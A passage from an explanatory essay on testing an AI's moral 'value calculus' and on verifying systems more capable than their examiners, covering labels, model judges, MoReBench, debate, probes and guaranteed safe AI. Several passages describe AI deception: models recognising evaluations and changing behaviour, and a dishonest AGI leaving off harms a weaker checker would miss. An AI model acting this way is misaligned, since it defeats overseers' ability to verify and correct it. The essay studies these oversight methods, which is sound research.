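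**4. Each version needs many runs.** The first 100 runs use the unchanged base case to show how much the AI varies by itself. The next 2,500 combine the five irrelevant versions with the five levels of missed doses, with 100 runs per combination. With 20 runs per combination, chance alone would typically shift a rate near 50 percent by 11 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 runs. Twenty runs per version are enough for the other rows of the table if the results are pooled, as Libert and colleagues did with their settled cases.

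**5. Testers should check the lists one feature at a time**, counting the runs that include each expected feature. Suppose the breach of confidence appears in 96 of 100 runs of the base case but only 80 of 100 after the football chat. The difference is more than three times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, so the chat is almost certainly making the AI leave out the breach more often. This drop could easily go unnoticed in an average similarity score. Testers should also count false entries and duplicates.

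**6. Scoring the choices and keeping the totals.** The tester calculates the four measures and the largest shift between wordings, then checks the numbers behind each choice. Because the arithmetic is fixed, rewording can change the choice only by changing the list or an estimated parameter. If one wording raises the AI's estimate of the risk of silence from 0.30 to 0.36, the total for silence rises from 3.0 to 3.6, just above the 3.5 for telling, and the AI rings. If another wording cuts the estimate from 0.30 to 0.05, the AI keeps quiet as before. A test that recorded only choices would miss this second error, though it is far larger than the first.

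## Measuring accuracy when people disagree about the right answer

An AI can pass every invariance test while making the same mistake in every version of a case, such as overlooking the danger of stopping a heart drug. To catch the mistake, an examiner needs reference labels, which are the answers counted as correct when measuring accuracy. Good labels are easy to find for some parts of a value calculus. For other parts, people disagree about the answer, and philosophers disagree about whether a correct answer exists.

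### Facts, forecasts and moral judgements

The home-care case contains questions of all three kinds:

| Question | Kind | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the patient skip her tablets? | fact | a pill count or blood test |
| Did she ask the AI not to tell her doctor? | fact | the transcript |
| How likely is harm if the AI keeps quiet? | forecast | what happened to many similar patients |
| Would telling the doctor wrong her? | moral judgement | disputed |
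| How many broken confidences are as bad as a heart attack? | moral judgement | disputed |

An examiner should score factual and moral questions separately. If an AI is right on 98 percent of factual questions and matches the labels on 70 percent of an equal number of moral ones, its average is 84 percent. A developer who sees only that average can't tell whether to improve the AI's sensors or the weights it gives to harms and benefits.

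Everyday words often combine different kinds of question. To call a statement a lie, an annotator has to decide whether it was false and whether the speaker knew it was. Records may settle the first question, but the second requires evidence about the speaker. Whether the lie was wrong is a third question, which records can't settle. If annotators only tick "wrongful lie" or "no wrongful lie", they could be disagreeing about any of the three. Even "harm" depends on a baseline, which the labelling instructions have to state.

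### Where reference labels come from

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and 52 of them compared the models' judgements with a reference standard. The standard often came from crowdworkers, who are cheap enough for a developer to ask a hundred of them about one case. But crowdworkers disagree a good deal. When Kilov and colleagues had people compare moral analyses of published stories, an average of 72 percent sided with the majority on which analysis was better, about the same as for the study's new stories.

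Most datasets keep only one annotation per item, as *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) points out, so they don't show where people disagree. Suppose 60 percent of people would call a certain disclosure wrong and 40 percent would not. Two people picked at random would agree only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A dataset with one label per case records either "wrong" or "fine", depending on whom the developer asked. On cases like this, no system can match more than 60 percent of the labels on average.

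Moral philosophers have thought harder about such cases but also disagree on verdicts. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 63 percent would turn the runaway trolley onto the side track and 13 percent would not. They agree much better on narrower questions. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, a benchmark for moral reasoning, had two experts judge whether responses by language models met certain written criteria. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

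kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.75 means the experts agreed 87.5 percent of the time. However, they were judging only whether a text makes a point, not whether the point is right.

Members of online communities have judged a huge number of real quarrels, but they usually read only one side's account. Hendrycks and colleagues used 95 percent agreement as the cutoff for including Reddit posts, so the figure doesn't measure how often Reddit users agree.

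Courts are a good source for what happened, because they hear both sides, examine evidence and give reasons, but they are a weaker source for how bad it was. Few disputes reach a judgement, and the law permits many wrongs, including most broken promises between friends. Damages also partly reflect lost income, so they can be higher for the death of a banker than for the death of a pensioner. In experiments with mock jurors, Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein found that people largely agreed on how outrageous a company's conduct was but awarded erratic sums of money. A developer who wants to label how serious harms are would therefore do better to ask people for ratings than for sums of money.

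Finally, an examiner can use only cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as poisoning a patient for her savings. These cases identify plainly broken systems, but a system that passes them may still do badly on contested cases, where a developer most needs help.

Another problem is that some responses to surveys on online recruitment platforms now come from language models. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that between 30 and 90 percent of responses on such platforms may be compromised, and a study in which up to 45 percent of submissions involved a language model. These estimates vary too widely to show how much of a given dataset is compromised, but according to another study they cite, even 3 to 7 percent can distort results.

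AI-written answers among the moral labels would make the systems under test look more accurate than they are. Suppose a model agrees with real people on 70 percent of cases and with AI-written answers on 95 percent. If 45 percent of the answers are AI-written, its measured agreement rises to 81 percent (0.55 × 70 + 0.45 × 95). A developer could check for this by asking a smaller group the same questions in a supervised room.

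### Why a model used as judge needs the ability under test

Many researchers avoid the cost of human labels by having a second language model grade the first. Kilov and colleagues cite work in which strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time on general tasks. But they see a "bootstrapping problem" in using a model to judge whether another has found the morally relevant facts, because an examiner would first have to know that the judge itself has the ability being tested.

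In the home-care case, a judge must recognise the drug's name and know the danger of stopping it to notice that the AI's list omits that danger. Suppose the AI and the judge each miss 10 percent of dangers. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 1 percent. If they learned from similar text and miss the same dangers, both miss the full 10 percent, and the judge gives the AI a perfect score.

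The argument that checking an answer is easier than producing one works better for false alarms than for omissions. A judge can reject "institutional harm to investors" as far-fetched just by reading the entry, but to spot a missing harm it has to search the situation for harms, which is the original task. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) considers a version of this argument and maintains that a model's skill at a task may still affect how well it judges that task. It also cites evidence that model judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions.

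The judge also needs the evidence. Even a capable judge can't discover the omission if it sees the AI's list but not the pharmacy record.

Grading can go wrong even with detailed professional standards. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public contracts. Another model graded their work, and its marks differed substantially from the human examiners' marks. Training model judges on human ratings does not fully solve the problem, because the judges inherit the raters' biases and inconsistencies, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes.

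If some trustworthy human labels exist, an examiner can use them to measure the judge's errors and correct for them. The simplest correction is:

true share of good lists = (share approved − share of bad lists approved) / (share of good lists approved − share of bad lists approved)

Suppose the judge approves 80 percent of the home-care AI's lists, and comparison with human labels shows that the judge approves 90 percent of good lists and 30 percent of bad ones. The true share of good lists is then (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 83 percent. If the judge actually approves half of the bad lists, the share falls to 75 percent, so the correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these error rates into the estimate, whereas most evaluations treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough fixes.

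In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, corrections of this kind can't reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. An examiner who needs 1,000 human labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge. In practice, they found even smaller savings.

### What "accurate" means to a realist, a constructivist and an expressivist

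If an AI matches 90 percent of trustworthy human labels on moral questions, what it got right depends on what moral claims are about.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. In the PhilPapers survey, about 62 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards this view. For a realist, a judgement is accurate if it matches those truths, and labels are only evidence of them. A realist would give most weight to labels from informed people who judged independently, because agreement among people who share a prejudice adds little evidence. An AI that disagreed with everybody might still be right, but comparing its judgements with people's labels could not show this.

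Constructivists hold that moral truths are the outcome of a suitable procedure, for example what informed people would accept if they had to justify their principles to one another. To test an AI, a constructivist would bring patients, nurses and relatives together, give them the facts, let them argue, and compare the AI's judgements with the rules they settle on, rather than with a quick vote by crowdworkers. Two constructivists who favour different procedures could therefore grade the same AI differently.

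An expressivist thinks that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, instead of describing a fact. Many expressivists still call moral claims true, but mostly as a way of endorsing them. Expressivists could accept one test of whether the AI correctly predicts which attitudes a particular group holds and how many people hold each, and another of whether the AI's judgements are consistent with one another. People would still have to decide whether to adopt those judgements, whatever the AI's accuracy score.

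A realist, a constructivist and an expressivist would read the disclosure with the 60–40 split differently. The realist would say that at least one side is mistaken, unless the case has no right answer. The constructivist would ask how much of the split would remain after discussion. The expressivist would say that an AI that predicts the split exactly has described people perfectly but has not settled what to do.

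Snoswell and colleagues argue that moral ground truth is generally unattainable outside extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree about most complex problems and different ways of combining their opinions give different answers. They therefore propose judging an AI by whether it reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. Only 10 of the 69 papers in their survey checked whether verdicts were reasonable.

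Accepting a range of answers suits a home-care AI better than requiring a single correct one, since a good nurse might either ring the doctor or speak to the patient again. But someone has to decide which answers are acceptable, and that is itself a moral judgement. A moral realist will add that whole societies have made this judgement badly, as when support for slavery was considered respectable.

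### Moral performance and moral competence

A model could also reach acceptable verdicts by imitation. Julia Haas and colleagues address this in a 2026 article in *Nature* that sets out how researchers should evaluate moral competence. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, summarise its argument. Haas and colleagues start from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the knowledge a speaker has, and performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. People's good performance usually points to competence, but with a language model the inference is unsafe, for three reasons:

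- **The facsimile problem.** The model may be reproducing patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case.
- **Moral multidimensionality.** A good judgement depends on many considerations that affect one another, some of them not moral at all.
- **Pluralism.** One model can produce answers from several incompatible moral outlooks, so it may have no stable position to test.

Freire and colleagues consider pluralism the most serious of these problems. For the home-care AI, the facsimile problem may matter more. If the AI lists the danger of stopping a beta blocker, it may only be repeating articles it has read. A better test would use an invented drug whose risks appear only in an attached leaflet, and then change the leaflet to see whether the AI's answer changes with it.

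Libert and colleagues also call their combined score "moral competence", but they calculate it from how steadily a model acts, which is performance under this distinction. Someone testing a value calculus need not decide whether a machine understands harm, but the distinction still matters in practice because an AI that imitates familiar cases may fail on unfamiliar ones that its tests left out.

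### MoReBench

When people disagree about the right verdict, a test can grade the reasoning behind it instead. MoReBench contains 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for grading analyses of them, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. The AI advises a person in about 59 percent of the dilemmas and acts on its own in the rest. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and weighted each from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical point, and a second expert reviewed them.

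A response scores 100 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight, and 0 if it does the reverse. A small rubric for the home-care case might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Response | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that stopping the drug may be dangerous | +3 | does | 3 |
| Considers the patient's request for secrecy | +2 | does not | 0 |
| Suggests speaking to her again first | +1 | does | 1 |
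| Recommends deceiving her | −3 | does not | 3 |

The response earns 7 of 9 points, or 78 percent. A blank page would earn 3 of 9 because it doesn't recommend deception. In MoReBench itself, where less than a tenth of the criteria describe faults, a blank page would earn about 10 points out of 100.

The language model GPT-oss-120b does the grading. This mostly avoids the bootstrapping problem because experts have already found the relevant points, and the judge only has to check whether a text includes them. The grading is still far from perfect. When Chiu and colleagues compared several judges with human experts, GPT-oss-120b had an F1 score of 76 in its worst category. GPT-5 scored 77 at about 80 times the cost.

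Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases to test whether the criteria favour one side of a dilemma. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference well within chance. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a modest bias, but the result suggests that people who disagree about a verdict can use the same rubric. Even careful expert work fell far short of full marks. The reader's summary *Notes on MoReBench* says the rubrics separate bad reasoning from good but don't reliably separate medium from high quality.

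The main results grade the models' thinking traces, the working they produce before an answer. These are the percentages of criteria satisfied for four of the 14 models and the average for all 14:

| Model | Identifying considerations | Clear process | Logical process | Helpful outcome | Harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
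| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| Average | 52.7 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

"Logical process" covers how a model weighs considerations against one another. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models are much better at avoiding harmful advice than at reasoning about trade-offs. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because a reasoning trace that contains little advice is unlikely to contain harmful advice. The scores barely correlated with results on mathematics or coding tests. Larger models often scored lower than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because the larger models write out less of their reasoning. Traces from commercial models are usually summaries, so a low score may reflect only what the summary left out.

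In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) graded final responses instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from last among these four models to first among 13, with a score of 75.1. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.6 and GPT-5.4 70.2. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 69.7. Either moral analysis takes little capability, or the benchmark doesn't measure how much better the larger models are at it.

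Zhu and Lazar blame the rubrics for much of the shortfall. MoReBench's instructions require criteria that most good responses would meet, but Zhu and Lazar found that 44 percent of the criteria were too specific. With reworded criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. However, GPT-5.4 proposed the new wording and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it, and both were among the models tested. The new criteria may also be so general that almost any sensible essay meets them, since GPT-5.4 scored 89.9 and Gemma 89.0.

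In their other experiment, models wrote rubrics for the same cases. This is closer to what a value calculus needs, because writing a rubric is much like listing the relevant features of a case. The rubrics by three leading models contained 84 to 89 percent of the content of the human ones. The models also listed many points that the experts had left out, but most of these concerned how to reason or present an answer. In 1,100 comparisons between a model's rubric and a human one, 917 points about consequences, harms and benefits appeared only in the human rubric and 878 only in the model's. The models therefore missed nearly one such point per comparison, and a value calculus would leave these out of its total. The usual rate is probably lower, because Zhu and Lazar picked cases where the experts seemed to have the most to add.

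### Rare harms

Even with perfect labels, a high accuracy figure can mislead when serious harms are rare. Suppose that one situation in 1,000 contains a serious harm. A detector has a sensitivity of 99 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, meaning it also correctly passes over 99 percent of harmless situations. In 100,000 situations, it produces these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
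| Serious harm | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No serious harm | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9 percent, are real. For half the alarms to be real, the developer would have to raise specificity to about 99.9 percent. Overall accuracy doesn't show how useful the detector is, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9 percent of the time, while this one is right 99 percent of the time.

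Whether 9 percent is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a nurse takes a minute to check each one, she spends about 11 minutes for every real harm she finds, which may be worthwhile. If the AI calls the doctor on its own, it breaks confidentiality needlessly about ten times for every time it has good reason to.

### Wrong labels

If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 95 percent. A classifier that has learned the labellers' mistakes can score higher, so once scores are near 95 percent, a further increase may mean that the classifier is getting worse.

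Wrong labels distort measured accuracy far more when harms are rare. Suppose labellers make random errors in 5 percent of the same 100,000 situations. They correctly label 95 of the 100 harms, but they also label 4,995 harmless situations as harmful. A perfect detector then appears to catch only 95 of the 5,090 situations labelled harmful, a sensitivity of less than 2 percent. Several people should therefore recheck every case labelled harmful, along with a sample of the rest. This corrects slips, but not errors that come from a misconception all the labellers share.

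### How many tests a safety claim needs

Suppose a detector catches every harm in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3 / n

If a system finds all 1,000 harms in a test, an examiner can say with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is below about 0.3 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harms with no misses, or about 47,000 with one miss.

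These situations must really contain a harm. If only one situation in 1,000 does, an examiner who sampled them as they occur would have to review 30 million. Writing them deliberately is much quicker, but the bound then applies only to harms like those the writers thought of. Thirty rewordings of one case don't count as 30 independent tests, because a detector that lacks information about a drug in that case will probably fail all of them.

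### Calibration, and when to ask

An examiner needs outcomes from many patients to check whether a forecast of 0.30 is right. A system is calibrated if events it gives a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. To test the home-care AI, an examiner could collect 1,000 cases in which it put the risk of harm from staying silent at 0.30, and count how many patients came to harm. If 400 did, the AI is underestimating the risk. This error changes its decision, because at 0.40 it should have rung the doctor.

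Calibration alone is not enough. If 30 percent of patients come to harm, an AI that gives every patient a 30 percent chance of harm is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. The outcome data are also incomplete. When the AI calls the doctor, nobody learns what would have happened without the call, so the examiner sees what happens without a call mostly for patients the AI judged safe. Records from before anyone used the AI can partly fill this gap.

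No later event settles who was right about a moral judgement. An examiner can still check the AI's calibration against people's opinions. If the AI is well calibrated, then among actions it expects 60 percent of people to condemn, the average share who condemn them will be about 60 percent. A constructivist or a realist would count this only as a test of how well the AI knows what people think.

A system with an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty can also work out when to look for more information. Suppose the home-care AI assigns equal probability to the patient's drug being safe or dangerous to stop. The risk of silence is 0.10 if stopping is safe and 0.50 if it is dangerous. With the original weights, telling the doctor totals 3.5 in both cases.

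1. If the AI decides now, the average risk is 0.30, silence totals 3.0, and it keeps quiet.
2. If it checks the pharmacy record first, it keeps quiet when the drug is safe, for a total of 1.0, and rings when the drug is dangerous, for a total of 3.5. The average is 2.25.

Checking therefore lowers the expected harm by 0.75, so the AI should check unless the delay and trouble would do more harm than that. If the two possible risks were 0.28 and 0.32, the AI would keep quiet whatever it found, so checking would not lower the expected harm. More facts also don't help when the doubt is about how much confidentiality matters, and the AI should then pass the decision to a person.

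Researchers have rarely tested whether models can tell when they need more information. Snoswell and colleagues found only three papers out of 69 on the question. In 2025, Kilov and colleagues asked models and lay people what else would be worth knowing about each published story, and raters judged four of the six models better at this than the lay people. But a model that can name a useful question when prompted may still act without asking it.

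An examiner also has to decide how to score a system that declines to answer. Suppose a system is right on 99 percent of 900 easy cases and 60 percent of 100 hard ones, which is 95.1 percent overall. If it hands all the hard cases to a nurse, its accuracy on the cases it answers rises to 99 percent, although its judgement has not improved. The examiner should report the system's accuracy, the share of cases it answered, and the nurse's accuracy on the rest.

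## Verifying a system more capable than its examiners

The tests described so far require someone who can tell whether the AI's list of harms is right, even if only by reading a pharmacy record. Suppose an AGI plans the medicines of a million patients and proposes a new combination of two old drugs. Nobody has tried the combination, so no test set contains it. If it damages the liver after six years, the doctors examining the plan may not see the harm however long they look. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a similar example from software, in which a model writes a million lines of complicated code and people can't tell whether it is safe to run.

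A long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a driverless car with a million safe miles probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while the roads stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. An AGI that runs a health service would change its surroundings far more. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) also reports that models often recognise an evaluation, speculate about what it tests and occasionally change their behaviour in response.

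The AGI's planning also makes verification harder. The AGI searches through many plans for one that its classifier will accept, so it tends to find the classifier's mistakes, whereas an ordinary classifier just sorts whatever situations come along.

### A weaker AI that checks for itself

Sweeney proposes a second, weaker AI, more like a tool than an agent, that makes its own measurements, does its own ethical calculation and compares the result with the AGI's. People could understand and test this checker more thoroughly than the AGI.

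How much a checker adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the AGI, as with a model that grades another model's lists. Suppose the AGI misses 1 percent of harms and the checker misses 10 percent. If their errors are independent, the checker misses a tenth of the harms that the AGI misses, so 0.1 percent of all harms get past both. If the checker misses everything that the AGI misses, the figure stays at 1 percent. Engineers do the same calculation for a car that detects obstacles with both a camera and a laser scanner, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that they may multiply the failure rates only if the failures are independent.

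The AGI and its checker are unlikely to miss harms independently, because a harm that a very capable system misses is probably hard for any system to detect. Independence is also difficult to measure, because an examiner would need a collection of harms that the AGI had missed and somebody had found in another way. The developer can at least avoid the worst designs, such as a checker that reads only the AGI's summary and so misses nearly everything the summary leaves out. A checker that orders its own blood tests has some chance of noticing a failing liver that the summary omitted.

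The 1 percent limit also depends on the AGI being honest. A dishonest AGI could choose a plan whose harm is among the 10 percent that the checker misses, and leave that harm off its own list. Sweeney acknowledges that an AGI might deceive the weaker AI in this way and does not consider the verification plan bulletproof.

People would also have to take the checker's objections seriously. If it wrongly objects to 5 percent of harmless plans, it will raise about 50,000 false alarms per million plans. Since serious harms are rare, the AGI will nearly always be right when it explains why an objection is mistaken. After a few hundred good explanations, the staff may stop reading them carefully.

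### Weak teachers and strong students

Another approach accepts that people's labels will be flawed and hopes that the stronger system learns what they meant. Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tested this with small models in place of people:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task.
2. The small model labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
3. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
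4. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the large model when it is trained on correct labels. If a teacher classifies 70 percent of cases correctly, its student classifies 80 percent correctly and the ceiling is 90 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher exactly would recover none of it.

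Four of the 22 language tasks came from the ETHICS dataset, so the experiment included moral judgements. Across all 22, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. They could do this because they had already learned a great deal in earlier training, and the labels only had to indicate which part of that knowledge to use.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median was about 25 percent. Burns and colleagues raised it to nearly 80 percent by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers. In its simplest form, this method averages the teacher's label with the student's current verdict. If the teacher puts the chance of harm at 0.3 and the student leans towards "harm", which counts as 1, equal weights give a new target of 0.65. This lets the student overrule a bad label, but it also reinforces any mistake the student is confident about.

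The results were much worse for reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer. Students on this task usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. This is a problem for a value calculus, because learning weights from people's choices is the same kind of task. Weak-to-strong training may be better suited to detecting harms than to weighing them.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment with a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of eight billion. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. Three of the four datasets without room came from ETHICS, and on these the teacher, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1. RoBERTa-large, which is not much smaller than this teacher, did poorly on parts of ETHICS, so these versions of the tasks may have contained a cue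 that gave away the answers. Either way, these three results don't show whether a strong model can correct a weak teacher's moral mistakes.

### Whether the student inherits the blind spots

Random errors in the labels do little damage because the AGI can't learn to predict them. Misconceptions that the labelers share are more dangerous. If no doctor ever labels slow liver damage as a harm, the AGI may learn to predict what doctors object to instead of what hurts patients, because the first fits the labels better.

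Burns and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it picked up the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct labels.

Burns and colleagues also found, encouragingly, that larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. It is doubtful whether this would carry over to human teachers, because the students had never been trained to imitate small models, while an AGI will probably have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and be very good at predicting what people would say. Burns and colleagues warn that this difference may make their results too optimistic.

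*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows theoretically that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the teachers' largest error lies in a direction the student can represent. A developer therefore can't choose labellers by their accuracy alone. An AGI could represent nearly any human misconception, so there might be few errors it was unable to learn.

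One remedy is to train the student only on the teacher's more reliable labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a network that predicts from the teacher's internal state whether each label is correct. Each student can then teach a larger one, and the gains build up along the chain. But if the teacher is a doctor, a developer cannot read the teacher's internal state in this way. The developer could use the doctor's stated confidence or response time instead, but neither would reveal a danger the doctor had never thought of.

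EleutherAI had the student relabel its own training data and start training again, but this did not consistently help. After many repetitions, the student would probably settle on whatever concept came most naturally to it, even if that concept was unrelated to the task. EleutherAI concludes that even when a model generalises in the right direction, somebody has to verify this with a better signal than ordinary human labels. For the drug combination, such a signal might be six years of liver tests.

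### Debate and assisted criticism

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges. They hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie. In the drug case, one copy of the AGI would argue that the combination is safe. The other would look for the strongest objection, such as an enzyme that both drugs block, and point to the page of the trial data that shows it. The doctor would then have to check one page instead of the whole plan.

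Experiments support using debate when the judge can check the decisive evidence. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the debaters could quote but the judges could not read. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent without any help. For weaker models acting as judges, accuracy rose from 48 to 76 percent.

However, the judges could understand the text and only lacked access to it. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied overseers that are less capable than the systems they oversee, measuring the gap on the Elo scale from chess. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten points out of eleven. With a gap that size, the overseer won 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game, but only 10 percent in a game about finding a backdoor hidden in code. Debate did much better than the other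 games they tried, but an overseer that loses almost half the time can't be the only safeguard for a million patients.

A long argument can also contain a mistake that neither side can find. If the AGI supports its plan with 500 steps of biochemistry and one of them is wrong, its opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to identify the faulty step. The judge then has no reason to prefer the honest side. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate meant to prevent this, in which one side breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Their mathematical proof that it works relies on assumptions about the claims, so whether it would work on real biochemistry is still an open question.

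Critics are easier to use than full debates. OpenAI researchers found in 2022 that people noticed about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. This helps people catch missing entries, which are the hardest mistakes to find when checking a feature list. For example, a doctor who would never have thought of an enzyme can look it up once a critic has named it.

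Debate is less useful for checking how a system weighs harms and benefits than for checking whether it has identified them correctly. One side may show that the combination will harm 40 patients and relieve 9,000, and the other may fail to dispute it. Whether the relief is worth the harm is still a moral question, and the more persuasive debater could win that argument without being right.

### Reading harm inside the model

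An examiner who can't judge the plan might still find out what the AGI predicts will happen. A neural network represents its input as long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict, for instance, whether the input text describes an injury. If a simple probe succeeds, the information must be present in the activations, even if the model's answer leaves it out.

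Burns and colleagues compared probes with ordinary training on some of their language tasks. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72 percent accuracy, while training the whole model on the same labels reached 82 percent, so a simple probe could not extract everything the model could learn. When they first trained the model on the weak teacher's labels and then fitted a probe with correct ones, accuracy rose to 78 percent, apparently because training on the flawed labels had made the right concept easier to find. In EleutherAI's experiments, probes trained only on the weak labels did worse than ordinary training on many datasets.

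Later work has used probes to detect dishonesty. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained them on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. The researchers still thought this too weak for a robust defence. In January 2026, a Google DeepMind team that built probes to detect misuse of Gemini reported that existing designs failed when the input changed in some important ways, especially from short texts to long ones. This matters for checking an AGI's plans, which would be very long.

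A probe trained on doctors' labels to recognise harmful plans inherits the doctors' blind spots, just as a student model might. A more promising use of probes is to look for a mismatch between the AGI's internal activity and the harms it lists. Suppose a probe for liver damage, trained on textbook cases that everyone agrees about, responds strongly while the AGI is planning, but the AGI doesn't list liver damage. The examiner then has a reason to investigate, even without understanding the plan. This method can expose a harm that the AGI recognised and left out, but not one it never thought of.

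### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that tests of any kind can provide enough assurance, and would require something closer to a proof. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, they write, whereas better theory has since cut the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically what would follow from the AI's actions;
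- a safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would capture everything people want in every situation. At level 1, a panel of people judges by intuition. At level 2, an AI interprets a rule written in ordinary language, such as "do no harm". At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, and neural networks connect its terms, such as "injury", to the world. A value calculus with learned detectors would be close to level 4. People could inspect its formula, but a proof that a system satisfies it would be only as reliable as the detectors.

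In one respect, a value calculus doesn't fit the framework. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that the AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to go on optimising. "Keep the risk of liver failure below 1 in 100,000" meets this requirement, but "Choose the plan with the highest total" doesn't, because a higher total may always be possible. A developer could avoid this problem by using the calculus to set a minimum standard instead of a quantity to maximise.

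A guarantee also weakens with time. If the world model may be wrong with probability ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step a day and an ε of 0.001, the guarantee is 90 percent after 100 days. It falls to 11 percent after six years, when the liver damage appears. This is a lower limit, so the plan may be much safer than the proof can show. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for world models that an agent keeps correcting as it gathers experience and that a verifier can still analyse. It describes a research programme more than a working system.

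### Can anyone specify harm?

Critics have mostly attacked the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call "harm" a vague predicate, with borderline cases where people disagree about whether someone was harmed. They cite Beckers and colleagues' work as a possible formal definition, but that definition still needs a person to choose the default utility, so the difficulty shifts to that choice. Robin Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* uses information theory to argue that any specification of something as external and ambiguous as harm must be incomplete.

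Andrew Dickson makes a more practical objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Nobody has proved that DNA synthesis machines can't be used to make smallpox, or that drones can't crash. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so some would already exist if they were anywhere near practical. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a piece of DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

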